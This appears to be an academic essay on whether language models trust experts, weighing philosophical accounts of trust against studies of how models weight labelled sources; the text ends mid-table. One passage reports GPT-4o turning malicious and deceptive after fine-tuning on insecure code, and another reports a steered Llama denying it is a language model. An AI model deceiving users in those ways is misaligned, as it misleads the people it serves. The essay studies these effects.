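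They propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The requirements concern beliefs about whether sentences are true, but we can adapt them to a belief that experts are reliable about banking.

The first requirement is accuracy. A state that represents how reliable sources are should be stronger for kinds of sources that are right more often. The second is coherence, which means the state shouldn't depend on wording. It should be about as strong for "nine people who have worked in banking for thirty years" as for "nine banking experts". A state that only responds to the word "experts" would probably not meet this requirement. Coherence is hard to achieve even for simple facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published method for reading beliefs from a model's internal states. Its accuracy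 on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

The third requirement, uniformity, is that the model should represent reliability in the same way across subjects. Researchers could then read off its estimate for medicine in the same way as its estimate for banking, even if it trusts experts more in one subject than in the other. The last requirement, use, is that the representation should affect what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella on a rainy day because it will keep the user dry. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start giving worse advice, such as taking a newspaper. Similarly, if they weaken the state that represents experts as reliable, the model should follow experts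 less.

A model that met all four requirements would have something like a belief about experts and would act on it. That would count as trust on the risk-assessment view, though not on Nguyen's. Meeting the requirements would also rule out the simplest shortcuts.

### Which accounts need felt experience

According to *AI Wellbeing*, most theories of belief and desire do not require felt experience for either state. It discusses one exception, a wide form of dispositionalism that counts felt reactions among the dispositions that make up a belief or desire. If the majority view is right, a system that feels nothing could trust on any account that requires only beliefs, expectations or estimates, such as the risk-assessment view and the accounts of Taddeo, Hardin and Hawley. Keren's account requires the capacity to respond to reasons, and Nguyen's requires dispositions to accept and not to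 question, so neither obviously requires feeling.

Holton's and Baier's accounts seem to require feeling, because the trustor must be able to feel betrayed. A model could meet a definition of betrayal without feeling, as a tendency to withdraw cooperation and demand an explanation, but that definition may not separate trust from reliance, as Baier used betrayal to do. A purchasing program might also drop a supplier and ask for an explanation when a delivery fails.

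### The weights, the conversation or the persona

Even if a language model meets one of these standards, we still have to say what the trustor is. One candidate is the model itself, meaning the trained weights and the computation they define. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers rejects this candidate because a model in this sense is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a single conversation may run on servers in several cities, and one chip may process many conversations at once.

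The remaining candidates are tied to a single conversation. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's argument that using many machines doesn't make a virtual instance a fiction, since an online shopping cart also runs on many machines and we still consider it real. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation so far. A thread can continue even if the company switches to a different model partway through.

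Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models during a conversation replaces one mind with another, if there are minds here at all. While processing a conversation, a model stores internal results that its later steps use, and a different model can't use them. Their example is a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers found that Claude had an internal feature for "rabbit" before it began the next line, which would end with that word. A new model that took over after "His hunger" would have those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Similarly, if the first model had assessed an expert, the second could produce a different assessment from the same transcript.

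Two conversations with the same weights and the same prompt can diverge. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from which passage preceded the answer. An attitude to experts that a model reaches by reasoning in one conversation may therefore be absent from another.

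The third candidate is the persona. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part that its prompt sets up. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one that also fits all the earlier answers. It never settled on an object, and they think it doesn't settle on a single character either. They say the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. If they are right, a chatbot's trust in experts belongs to the character and doesn't show that the simulator trusts anyone, just as Dr Watson's trust in Sherlock Holmes tells us nothing about an actor who plays Watson.

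Their essay is mainly about models before preference training, and characters may be more stable after it. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recurring set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character, and they think the helpful assistant is one. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, as if the training had brought out a villainous persona that was already available.

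### One model, two personas

Suppose a company runs two services on the same weights. One system prompt describes Ada, a hospital librarian, and the other describes Rex, a radio host who thinks experts are paid to lie. When the prompt doesn't report anyone else's answers, both give YES on the bank question log-odds of 1, a probability of about 0.73. When a user adds that nine experts said NO, Ada's log-odds fall to −1.5 and she answers NO, while Rex's rise to 2 and he answers YES.

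Averaging the two shifts, −2.5 and +1, wouldn't tell us whether the weights trust experts. The average, −0.75, suggests slight trust, which is false of both conversations. The model follows experts when it plays Ada and opposes them when it plays Rex, so it can produce either attitude. A lawyer who argues for different sides in different cases can do this too, but she also has her own opinion of the witnesses. On Shanahan and colleagues' view, there is no such opinion behind Ada and Rex.

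If each conversation is a separate trustor, Ada's conversation trusts experts and Rex's distrusts them, and the two conflict no more than two people who disagree. But Rex's user might tell him to drop the act, and he might then become a polite assistant who respects experts. It seems more natural to say that one character has replaced another than that the conversation has changed its mind. This favours treating the persona as the trustor.

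Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, is more sceptical. He argues that if one instruction to act as a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, we are describing a prediction about the context and not a psychological state. This is a good reason not to attribute Rex's distrust to the weights. It is a weaker reason not to attribute it to Rex himself, provided that he is consistent. If he also bets against experts and refuses to consult them, we can predict a lot of his behaviour by treating him as someone who distrusts them.

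The character's scorn might still be only talk. We could test this by giving him something to lose, such as a sick daughter whose doctors all recommend the same drug. If he follows their advice, he resembles the people in Schwitzgebel's example who say one thing and do another. If he refuses it, the model may just be playing him well. Looking inside the model might not reveal a hidden opinion either. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that even a model's internal marking of claims as true or false changes with the persona.

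Personas can also overlap. In one exchange in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a role-playing Llama 3.3 70B was asked whether it was a large language model, and it replied that it was one but was also an engineer. After researchers altered its internal activity to push it away from the assistant persona, it denied being a language model. This overlap makes it harder to treat a persona as the thing that trusts, though a persona still explains the difference between Ada and Rex better than the weights do. Bajaj and Tiganj's results are therefore best read as describing how instruction-trained models respond to certain prompts, and we can't assume that the same weights would respond the same way in every role.

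### Memory, betrayal and trust that grows

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a standard model can learn from what it reads within a conversation but carries nothing over to the next. Some developers make this a rule for the persona. In *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a prompt for a voice companion includes the rules that every call starts fresh and that the companion must never imply that there was an earlier one.

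This limits what a model could risk by trusting. If the nine experts are wrong about the bank, the user gets a wrong answer, but the model faces no later consequences. A model working on a long task has a little more at stake, because bad advice early on may make the task fail. That failure is a loss for the model only if the goal is in some sense its own.

Betrayal also takes time, because the trustor has to rely on someone first and learn of the betrayal later. The exchange in the bank prompt ends with NO, before the model could learn anything more. In a longer conversation, the user could reveal that the experts had lied, and the thread or instance that relied on them would still be there to respond. But the philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose argument Beckmann and Butlin discuss, thinks that if anything in a language model could be conscious, it must be the hardware or a single forward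 pass, the run of the model that produces one token. If he is right, a forward pass that accepted the experts' word would be over long before anyone exposed them. The hardware would last, but it would be processing strangers' conversations at the same time. This makes Holton's account very hard for a model to satisfy, even if we grant that it has feelings.

Trust that grows with experience can start within one conversation. If a source has been right eight times out of ten, the model can use that record, much as Taddeo's buyer does. The record is gone in the next conversation, and the model has only what its weights encode from training about experts in general. That is closer to knowing a profession's reputation than to having dealt with these nine people.

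Some chatbots now store notes from past conversations and add them to later prompts. With a note that the user's brother has been right about tax eight times out of ten, a model can carry its reliance on him from one conversation to the next, and that reliance can grow or shrink over months. Stored notes also make it easier for a model to fit Hardin's account, since a companion chatbot with a record of earlier calls has some basis for expecting more calls and for expecting the caller to care about staying on good terms.

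However, a note is only text, so the company could give it to a different model, which would then rely on the brother without ever having dealt with him. On Chalmers's view, a single thread might continue if the new model takes over the conversation, whereas Beckmann and Butlin would see the new model as a separate entity reading its predecessor's files. A note also doesn't preserve the kind of unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes, because the model has to read the note in each new conversation and could doubt it.

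### Trust as shorthand

On a deflationary view, "the model trusts experts" is only shorthand for a pattern of weighting, in which an answer labelled "experts" shifts the log-odds further than the same answer labelled "friends". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers another way to keep the ordinary words without taking them literally, by treating talk with chatbots as make-believe. The shorthand is also precise, and researchers can measure a shift in log-odds without settling whether the trustor is Rex or the weights.

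A language model's training objective can't settle whether it trusts anyone. One common argument for deflation is that a model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and we still keep track of the truth in some areas because it helps. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also criticizes arguments that try to debunk mental states in language models. These replies leave open whether a model trusts anyone.

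A better objection to the shorthand is that it may leave something out, though it is enough for Bajaj and Tiganj's finding about labels. In Smolin and Wilder's study, predictions for the best models stayed accurate for kinds of decisions and subject areas that the researchers hadn't used to fit the predictions. If a single estimate of a model's reliance on experts were equally accurate, it would explain why the model's bets, choice of advisers and willingness to skip checks rise and fall together. A deflationist could describe each of these as another pattern of weighting, but a long enough list of such patterns would be hard to tell apart from a dispositionalist's profile of trust. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still refuse to call the inferred number a belief.

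## Do models treat a source's word as evidence?

On the risk-assessment view, a model trusts experts if it follows them because of an implicit reliability model, meaning an unstated estimate of how often they are right. We can't read this estimate directly from a model's answers, but we can work out how a rational reasoner would use such an estimate and compare that with what models do.

### The Bayesian rule

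Suppose a source who is right with probability r answers NO to a yes-or-no question. The probability of that answer is r if NO is correct and 1 − r if YES is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of NO by the ratio of the two, r/(1 − r). In the museum example, the friend was right four times out of five, so his word changed the woman's odds by a factor of 4.

If k sources all answer NO and make their mistakes independently, the two probabilities become r^k and (1 − r)^k. Taking logarithms gives:

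log-odds of NO with the sources = log-odds of NO without them + k × ln(r/(1 − r))

Nine experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time would add 9 × 1.39, or about 12.5, to the log-odds, nine times as much as one expert. Sources who are right half the time add nothing, and sources who are usually wrong should push the model towards the opposite answer. The rule also implies that the shift is the same whether the model was undecided or nearly sure.

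A single number for each source is enough here because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the general rule, in which the shift also depends on how often the source makes the particular mistake. In their example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. If this calculator is often off by ten, its 137 is weak evidence against 127, even if it gets most sums right.

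### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj tested four models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Grok-3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) on three sets of 300 yes-or-no questions. BoolQ questions come with a passage to read, StrategyQA questions need several unstated steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions ask for a moral judgement about a short scenario. Each model answered every question first on its own, and then again with a line reporting that 1, 3, 5 or 9 friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer. That answer was right about half the time.

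The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had all given it, and how often they were wrong when no answer was reported.

| Questions | Wrong with no reported answer (range over the four models) | Wrong with nine wrong experts | Wrong with nine wrong LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

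The figures for nine friends were within two percentage points of those for nine LLMs.

A model that ignored the experts would still agree with them whenever it would have made the same mistake alone. On BoolQ, the models' own errors explain 10 to 12 of the 16 points in the last column, so the other LLMs added only 4 to 6 points, while the experts added 24 to 26. On ETHICS, the range of error rates is so wide that the other LLMs may have added anywhere from almost nothing to 25 points. The difference between the two labels is more informative because both figures include the models' own errors. It was 20.5 points on BoolQ, 23.5 on StrategyQA and 25.2 on ETHICS.

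The models followed wrong experts most often on moral questions. They were also less accurate on these questions to begin with, and probably less sure of many of their answers. The same shift in log-odds changes more answers when a model starts out close to undecided, so the higher rate doesn't show that the models trust moral experts more than others.

In a second experiment, the prompt reported conflicting answers from one human and one LLM. Bajaj and Tiganj ran each question twice, once with the human right and once with the LLM right. The models mostly kept their original answers. When the human was an expert, they changed about 7 per cent of their answers on BoolQ and StrategyQA and 13 per cent on ETHICS. When the human was a friend, the figures were about 4 per cent and 10 per cent.

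| When a model changed its answer, it moved to the human's side | BoolQ | StrategyQA | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against an LLM | 91% | 95% | 81% |
| Friend against an LLM | 40% | 38% | 28% |

Friends and other LLMs had seemed about equally influential in the first experiment, but when the two directly contradicted each other, the models that changed their answers usually agreed with the other LLM.

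### How reliable would the experts have to be?

Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds moved on BoolQ when nine sources gave the wrong answer. The shift was 7.97 when the sources were experts. If the experts are independent, each contributed 7.97/9, or 0.886. Since e^0.886 is 2.42, the implied r is 2.42/3.42, or 0.71. If the nine count as a single source, r/(1 − r) is e^7.97, or about 2,900.

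| Label | Shift in log-odds | Implied r, nine independent sources | Implied r, nine counted as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.97 | 0.71 | 0.9997 |
| Other LLMs | 3.70 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Friends | 2.31 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Neither figure for the experts is believable. The four models answered 88 to 90 per cent of BoolQ questions correctly on their own, so an r of 0.71 would mean that a domain expert was less accurate than the models. An r of 0.9997 would mean that an expert made one mistake in about 2,900 questions.

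The truth is probably between these extremes, because experts learn from the same textbooks and tend to make the same mistakes. About 3.6 independent experts, each right 90 per cent of the time, would produce a shift of 7.97. Kawada and Kellis likewise found that repeated evidence moved models by less than the sum of each piece's separate effect.

The rule also assumes that a model gives full weight to its earlier view. Kawada and Kellis estimated this weight for nine models on arithmetic problems and found values between 0.20 and 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1. When a model discounts its own view, the effect is easy to mistake for trust in the source. If a model's log-odds for YES are 6 and it halves them whenever anyone disagrees, it moves 3 towards NO even if it gives the other person's word no weight.

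The second experiment suggests that Llama 3.3 70B does something like this. Its log-odds moved 0.09 towards a friend's answer when the friend was wrong and an LLM was right, but 2.48 away from the friend's answer when the friend was right and the LLM was wrong. Under Bayes' rule the two shifts should be equal, because the sources have the same labels in both cases. The figures are consistent with Llama favouring the LLM over the friend by about 1.2 in log-odds, and also losing about 1.3 from its log-odds for the right answer whenever the two disagree.

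When the human was a wrong expert, the log-odds moved 2.98 towards the expert. Subtracting the same 1.3 leaves an advantage of about 1.7 for one expert over one LLM. With nine of each, the difference between the two labels was 4.27 (7.97 − 3.70). Nine experts therefore have roughly two and a half times the effect of one, so the label seems to matter much more than the number of people who carry it.

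The calculation assumes natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the 0.71 would fall to 0.65, and with base-10 it would rise to 0.88. With all three bases, experts come out as more reliable than LLMs, and LLMs as more reliable than friends. A model that estimates each source's accuracy could produce that order, but so could a model that has only learned to react more strongly to some labels than to others.

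### Is it a mistake to follow invented experts?

Bajaj and Tiganj call it harmful conformity when a model follows a wrong answer. Over the whole experiment, the experts were right only half the time (r = 0.5), so the correct shift was zero, and a reasoner who knew their accuracy would have ignored them.

But the model receives each prompt separately, and nothing in a prompt suggests that the experts are invented or that their answer was chosen at random. It can't infer this from earlier questions either, because it carries nothing over from one prompt to the next.

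A doctor who acts on a skilfully forged laboratory report has been deceived, but she hasn't reasoned badly. Similarly, a model that follows nine experts may be doing what usually gives the right answer, because most people who report what experts told them aren't making it up. The lost accuracy shows that a false label can mislead a model, which matters to anyone who builds systems that read untrusted text, but it doesn't show that the model has misjudged experts. Bajaj and Tiganj partly acknowledge this, writing that they measured sensitivity to framing and not calibrated learning about reliability.

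The objection justifies only a limited shift, though. Suppose a model allows a 1 per cent chance that the user made the line up, and a user who invents it is equally likely to write YES or NO. Even if real experts never erred, the user would report NO with probability 0.995 if NO were correct and 0.005 if it weren't. The ratio is 199, so the log-odds should move by no more than 5.3, however many experts there are. To justify 7.97, the model would have to put the chance of invention below about one in 1,400, which is a lot of trust to place in a stranger's unsupported sentence. A model that also discounts its own view could reach 7.97 while doubting the user more.

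To find out whether a model uses an estimate of a source's accuracy, researchers need to change the information it is given about that accuracy and see whether its answers change by the right amount.

### Stated accuracy

The most direct way to test this is to state the source's accuracy in the prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The prompt for each four-option question described a predictor that was correct with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random, and then gave its prediction. By Bayes' rule, the prediction should shift the log-odds of the predicted option against any other by ln(3r/(1 − r)), which is zero at r = 25 per cent because a random guess is right that often.

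| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

If a predictor is never right, whatever it predicts must be false, yet both models moved towards its prediction. When the predictor was right 95 per cent of the time, Qwen shifted by almost exactly the correct amount, so anyone who had tested only very accurate sources would have concluded that Qwen weighs evidence correctly.

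The models could move away from an option when the prompt told them to reject it. When a professor thought that the answer was *not* a certain option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models did not discount a prediction when its source had a low accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also attributed answers to a professor, a friend and a dog. Attributing an answer to the dog raised its log-odds by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the friend had about the same effect. Attributing it to the professor raised them by 3.86 and 3.42. Even "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by 0.44 in both models. Since a dog knows nothing about the questions, only the professor's additional effect, about 1.5 in Qwen and 1.3 in Gemma, could reflect an estimate of what professors know. The dog's effect might still be reasonable if a user who mentions its opinion is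 probably hinting at the right answer, though the evidence would then come from the user rather than the dog.

The models in Guo and colleagues' study behaved as the rule requires in one respect. Their average shift was about the same whether they had thought an option likely or unlikely, so they did not discount their own views in the way Kawada and Kellis describe. They reasoned before answering, which may explain the difference. But a constant shift is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning, because Guo and colleagues produced a similar pattern in a tiny artificial model by rewarding it for following hints. Guo and colleagues tested no language model above about 4 billion parameters, and say larger ones may behave differently.

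### Known reputations

Another approach uses real sources that a model has read about in training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a certain news site had given a different figure, and asked again. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable according to a composite of published ratings.

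The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested hardly distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer was 0.02 to 0.06. When they compared two sites on the same question, the more reliable one produced the larger change 51 or 52 per cent of the time. The models responded slightly more to a site's popularity than to its reliability. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling good sources from bad.

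This was only partly because the models lacked knowledge of the sites' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before reconsidering their answers, the ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41. The changes in the models' answers then correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. So the models have a moderately accurate estimate of how reliable news sites are, but make little use of it unless they are first asked to state it. This only partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, that a belief-like state should affect what the model does.

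The test may be somewhat unfair to the models, because a newspaper's general reputation is weak evidence that it has the right figure for pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the claim. The bank prompt, by contrast, calls its experts "domain experts", which presents them as experts on the question at hand.

### Sources with a track record

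Psychologists study the same problem in children by giving informants a track record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) summarises this research. In experiments by Melissa Koenig, Paul Harris and colleagues, preschool children watched two people name familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. When the two then gave different names for an unfamiliar object, the children preferred the name given by the accurate person. Other studies found that children distinguish people who were right on their own from people who had help, and expect a specialist's knowledge to have limits.

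These experiments are more informative than a label because, if the two adults differ only in what they got right, a preference for one must depend on their track records.

Guan gave six language models a similar problem. Two men in a fictional village forecast the level of the river every week, and a log in the prompt shows that one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models rated a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points higher, on a 100-point scale of how likely it was to be true, when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. If the forecast is as likely to be true as false beforehand, success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 justify a difference of about 40 points, or slightly less because the record is short. All six models used the record, but most used it too little.

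Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose log-odds moved by 7.97 when nine experts disagreed with it, had the smallest difference, 15.5 points. The two experiments use different measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, a model with one general way of estimating reliability should respond strongly to a source's record of being right, since that is better evidence than the word "experts".

Guan then tested how much a forecaster's record affects models' trust in him on other subjects. One of the two forecasters said either that a fever in the village came from conditions in the goat pens or that it came from the spirits of the burial ground. Five models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credence than the other about natural causes, but at most 6 points more about spirits. Llama gave him only 3 points more about natural causes and none about spirits.

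The models initially rated the claims about spirits very unlikely, which could have left little room for differences. When Guan asked them to answer as villagers who assume spirits exist, their initial ratings of those claims were between 26 and 63 points, and four of the five models that had shown the gap still showed it.

The models' answers also depended on how the forecaster explained his success. With the same record, his advantage on natural causes was 5 to 18 points smaller if he said a river spirit told him what would happen than if he said he read a marked post in the water. In two models, claiming an "intuitive sense of the river" reduced his advantage just as much, so the lack of a method others can check may matter more than the spirit. Like the children who expect specialists to have limits, these models treat reliability as specific to a person and a subject, which is also how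 philosophers usually describe trust. But there is no formula for how much a good record with rivers should count when the subject is fever, so we can't say whether the models gave it the right weight.

Other studies let a source's track record grow over time. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a model estimated each reporter's reliability, then learned whether the report was true. Its estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as the record grew. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had models build a profile of each fellow model from earlier exchanges before deciding which to follow. With this method, a model with 4 billion parameters did better than one with 30 billion without access to the history.

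Engineers can also keep the estimate of a source's reliability outside the model. The memory in *BaRe-Mem* (2026) starts every adviser at a reliability of 1/2, then raises or lowers that figure as the adviser's answers turn out to be right or wrong. In such a system, nine experts with no track record would not change the log-odds. If Llama's response to them comes from an estimate of their reliability, that estimate must have been above 1/2 before the conversation began.

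### From an estimate to a decision

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether models could estimate an imperfect partner's reliability and whether they knew how to act on that estimate. In each of 324 scenarios, the model made three decisions, such as whether to delegate a task, check the partner's work or take over. The prompt included the costs and the rules that governed the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

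GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97 per cent of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 57 to 81 per cent. Sol's results are a reason to be cautious about generalising from Guo and colleagues' small models. But a scenario that spells out its rules and costs is also easier to reason about than a passing remark about nine experts.

Models that responded to evidence did not always respond by the right amount. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice in both histories in only 86 per cent of the pairs. In one pair, the cheapest policy was to keep the basic contract after the partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after the partner failed. Sonnet updated in the right direction but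 started out too cautious, so it chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure.

Sonnet also paid to test its partner in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the test was not worth the cost. Taddeo measures trust by the effort that the trustor saves on supervision, so on that account Sonnet did not trust its partner, even though it had read the partner's record correctly. A study that measured only whether the model adjusts to evidence would not have detected this lack of trust.

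### Competence and motives

The number r combines a source's competence and honesty, because a source can be wrong through ignorance or dishonesty. In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues called people's capacity to guard against misinformation from others "epistemic vigilance". *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into vigilance about competence and vigilance about motives. People have both; for example, research cited in *Under the Influence* (2026) found that people consider a scientific result less credible once they learn that a private company paid for it.

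Wu and colleagues began with a guessing game for two players. The second player saw either advice from the first player or the first player's real answer, secretly observed. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing second, moved further towards a secretly observed answer than towards advice. They also moved further when the two players shared a reward than when they competed. A rule that gives each source one fixed weight can't explain these differences, since the first player was the same in every case.

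In the next experiment, someone recommended a product in finance, medicine or real estate. Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and what the speaker stood to gain. They compared the models' answers with a Bayesian model of a listener who assumes that the speaker values each outcome as follows:

R = λ × (benefit to the listener) + (1 − λ) × (benefit to the speaker)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A stranger who earns a large commission on a product would recommend it whether or not it was good, so his recommendation is weak evidence that the product is good. The listener's sister, who earns nothing from the sale, would recommend it only if she thought it would help the listener.

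GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.91 with this ideal listener's, and three other large chat models scored between 0.79 and 0.88. Models trained to reason at length scored lower, at about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues gave the ideal listener each model's own ratings of the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives, so the correlations measure whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. The models also judged all 16 combinations of speaker and incentive in a single conversation, which made the differences easy to notice.

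The pattern nearly disappeared with real advertising. When Wu and colleagues gave three models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, the correlations with the ideal listener fell below 0.2. Prompting the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but never above about 0.31. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the failure resembles the one with news sites, where the models also made more use of what they had learned about a source after a prompt drew attention to it.

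The "friends" label may also have a weak effect partly because it suggests goodwill but no knowledge of banks. On a factual question, a well-meaning source who is only guessing has an r of about 0.5. If models separate competence from motives, experts' advantage over friends should shrink when the experts have something to sell.

### How training could teach reliability

If a model estimates that experts are reliable, it must have learned this in training, even though the first stage of training doesn't label sentences as true or false. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed one way this could happen.

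In one experiment, researchers took a model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it further on questions and answers about famous people, whose names they had replaced with random strings. For example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" might be "Queen". Separate training texts linked these aliases to names, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. Texts with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and texts with another tag never did.

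In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new texts that linked new aliases to names. Both tags appeared, but without questions or answers to show which was reliable. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about aliases that the reliable tag had introduced than about those the other tag had introduced. It had learned to learn more from one source than from the other, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. The tags were random strings, so the difference can't have come from anything the model already associated with them. The effect was small, but it was larger in larger models and when the tag indicated reliability more consistently.

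When the reliable tag was right most of the time but not always, the model even absorbed its false statements more readily than true statements from the unreliable tag. A model that had learned about experts in this way would follow them because of their track record, even when they were wrong. However, when the researchers asked directly which name belonged to an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

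The experiment differs from the bank prompt because the tags affected what the model learned in training, not how much it relied on a sentence in its prompt. The model also judged reliability by agreement with other texts. If every document on a subject repeated the same error, a source that corrected it would seem less reliable than one that repeated it. A model can learn in this way that other texts tend to agree with experts. On most subjects, that agreement is a good guide to whether the experts are right, but a model could learn the pattern without representing anyone's accuracy.

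## Learned shortcuts and compliance with instructions

A model could repeat the experts' NO about the bank without estimating how reliable they are, either because it learned a shortcut or because it is complying with what the user seems to want.

### What predicting text can teach

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 passages that quote experts on a yes-or-no question and later state an answer. In 900 of them, that answer matches the experts'. To predict these passages well, the model should give the experts' answer a probability of 0.9, which is a log-odds preference of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

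The 0.9 measures how often writers agree with the experts they quote, so it is not the r in Bayes' rule, though it looks similar. If the experts had been wrong in half the passages and the writers had repeated their mistakes, the model would still have learned 0.9.

An even simpler shortcut is to copy a word that has already appeared, which is often a good guess. If the first paragraph of a report gives a company's headquarters as Leeds, Leeds will probably appear again later. A model can learn to copy without keeping track of who said the word. In the bank prompt, NO appears in both the experts' answer and the instruction to reply YES or NO, while YES appears only in the instruction. That could push a model towards NO whoever gave the answer.

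Copying can't explain why experts have more influence than friends, because the prompt contains the same number of NOs in both cases. It might explain part of the influence that all the labels share, including the dog's influence on the small models in Guo and colleagues' study. But those models also moved away from an option when a professor said it was *not* the answer, and simple copying would have moved them towards it.

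Merely mentioning a wrong answer can also mislead a model. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Some prompts then added true statements about a plausible wrong answer, attributed to other agents or an article. If the right answer was Newton, for example, the prompt might contain correct facts about Leibniz. These statements lowered accuracy, and the drop was much larger on questions where the model lacked related knowledge to support the right answer. Trust in a source can't explain these errors, because no source had claimed that the wrong answer was correct.

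### Who says it, and how often

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the effect of a source from the effect of repetition. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt showed a model two tables about a fictional person, place or thing. The tables differed in only one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

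The sources were fictional too, so that the models couldn't rely on their reputations. They included government agencies such as the civil registry of an invented town, local newspapers, private individuals with ordinary names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers compared the probability of each answer with and without the sources, and showed the tables in both orders. If a model gave one nationality a probability of 50 per cent without sources and 62 per cent with them, the sources raised that answer's probability by 12 percentage points.

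All the models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

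This order could reflect an estimate of reliability, since a civil registry is more likely than a stranger online to know someone's nationality. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side an advantage in three ways. They attributed its table to two users, showed the table twice under one user's name, or showed it twice under two names. The government's table always appeared once. The figures below are the average changes in the models' preference.

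| Social media side | One user | Two users |
|---|---|---|
| Table shown once | starting point | 6.2 points |
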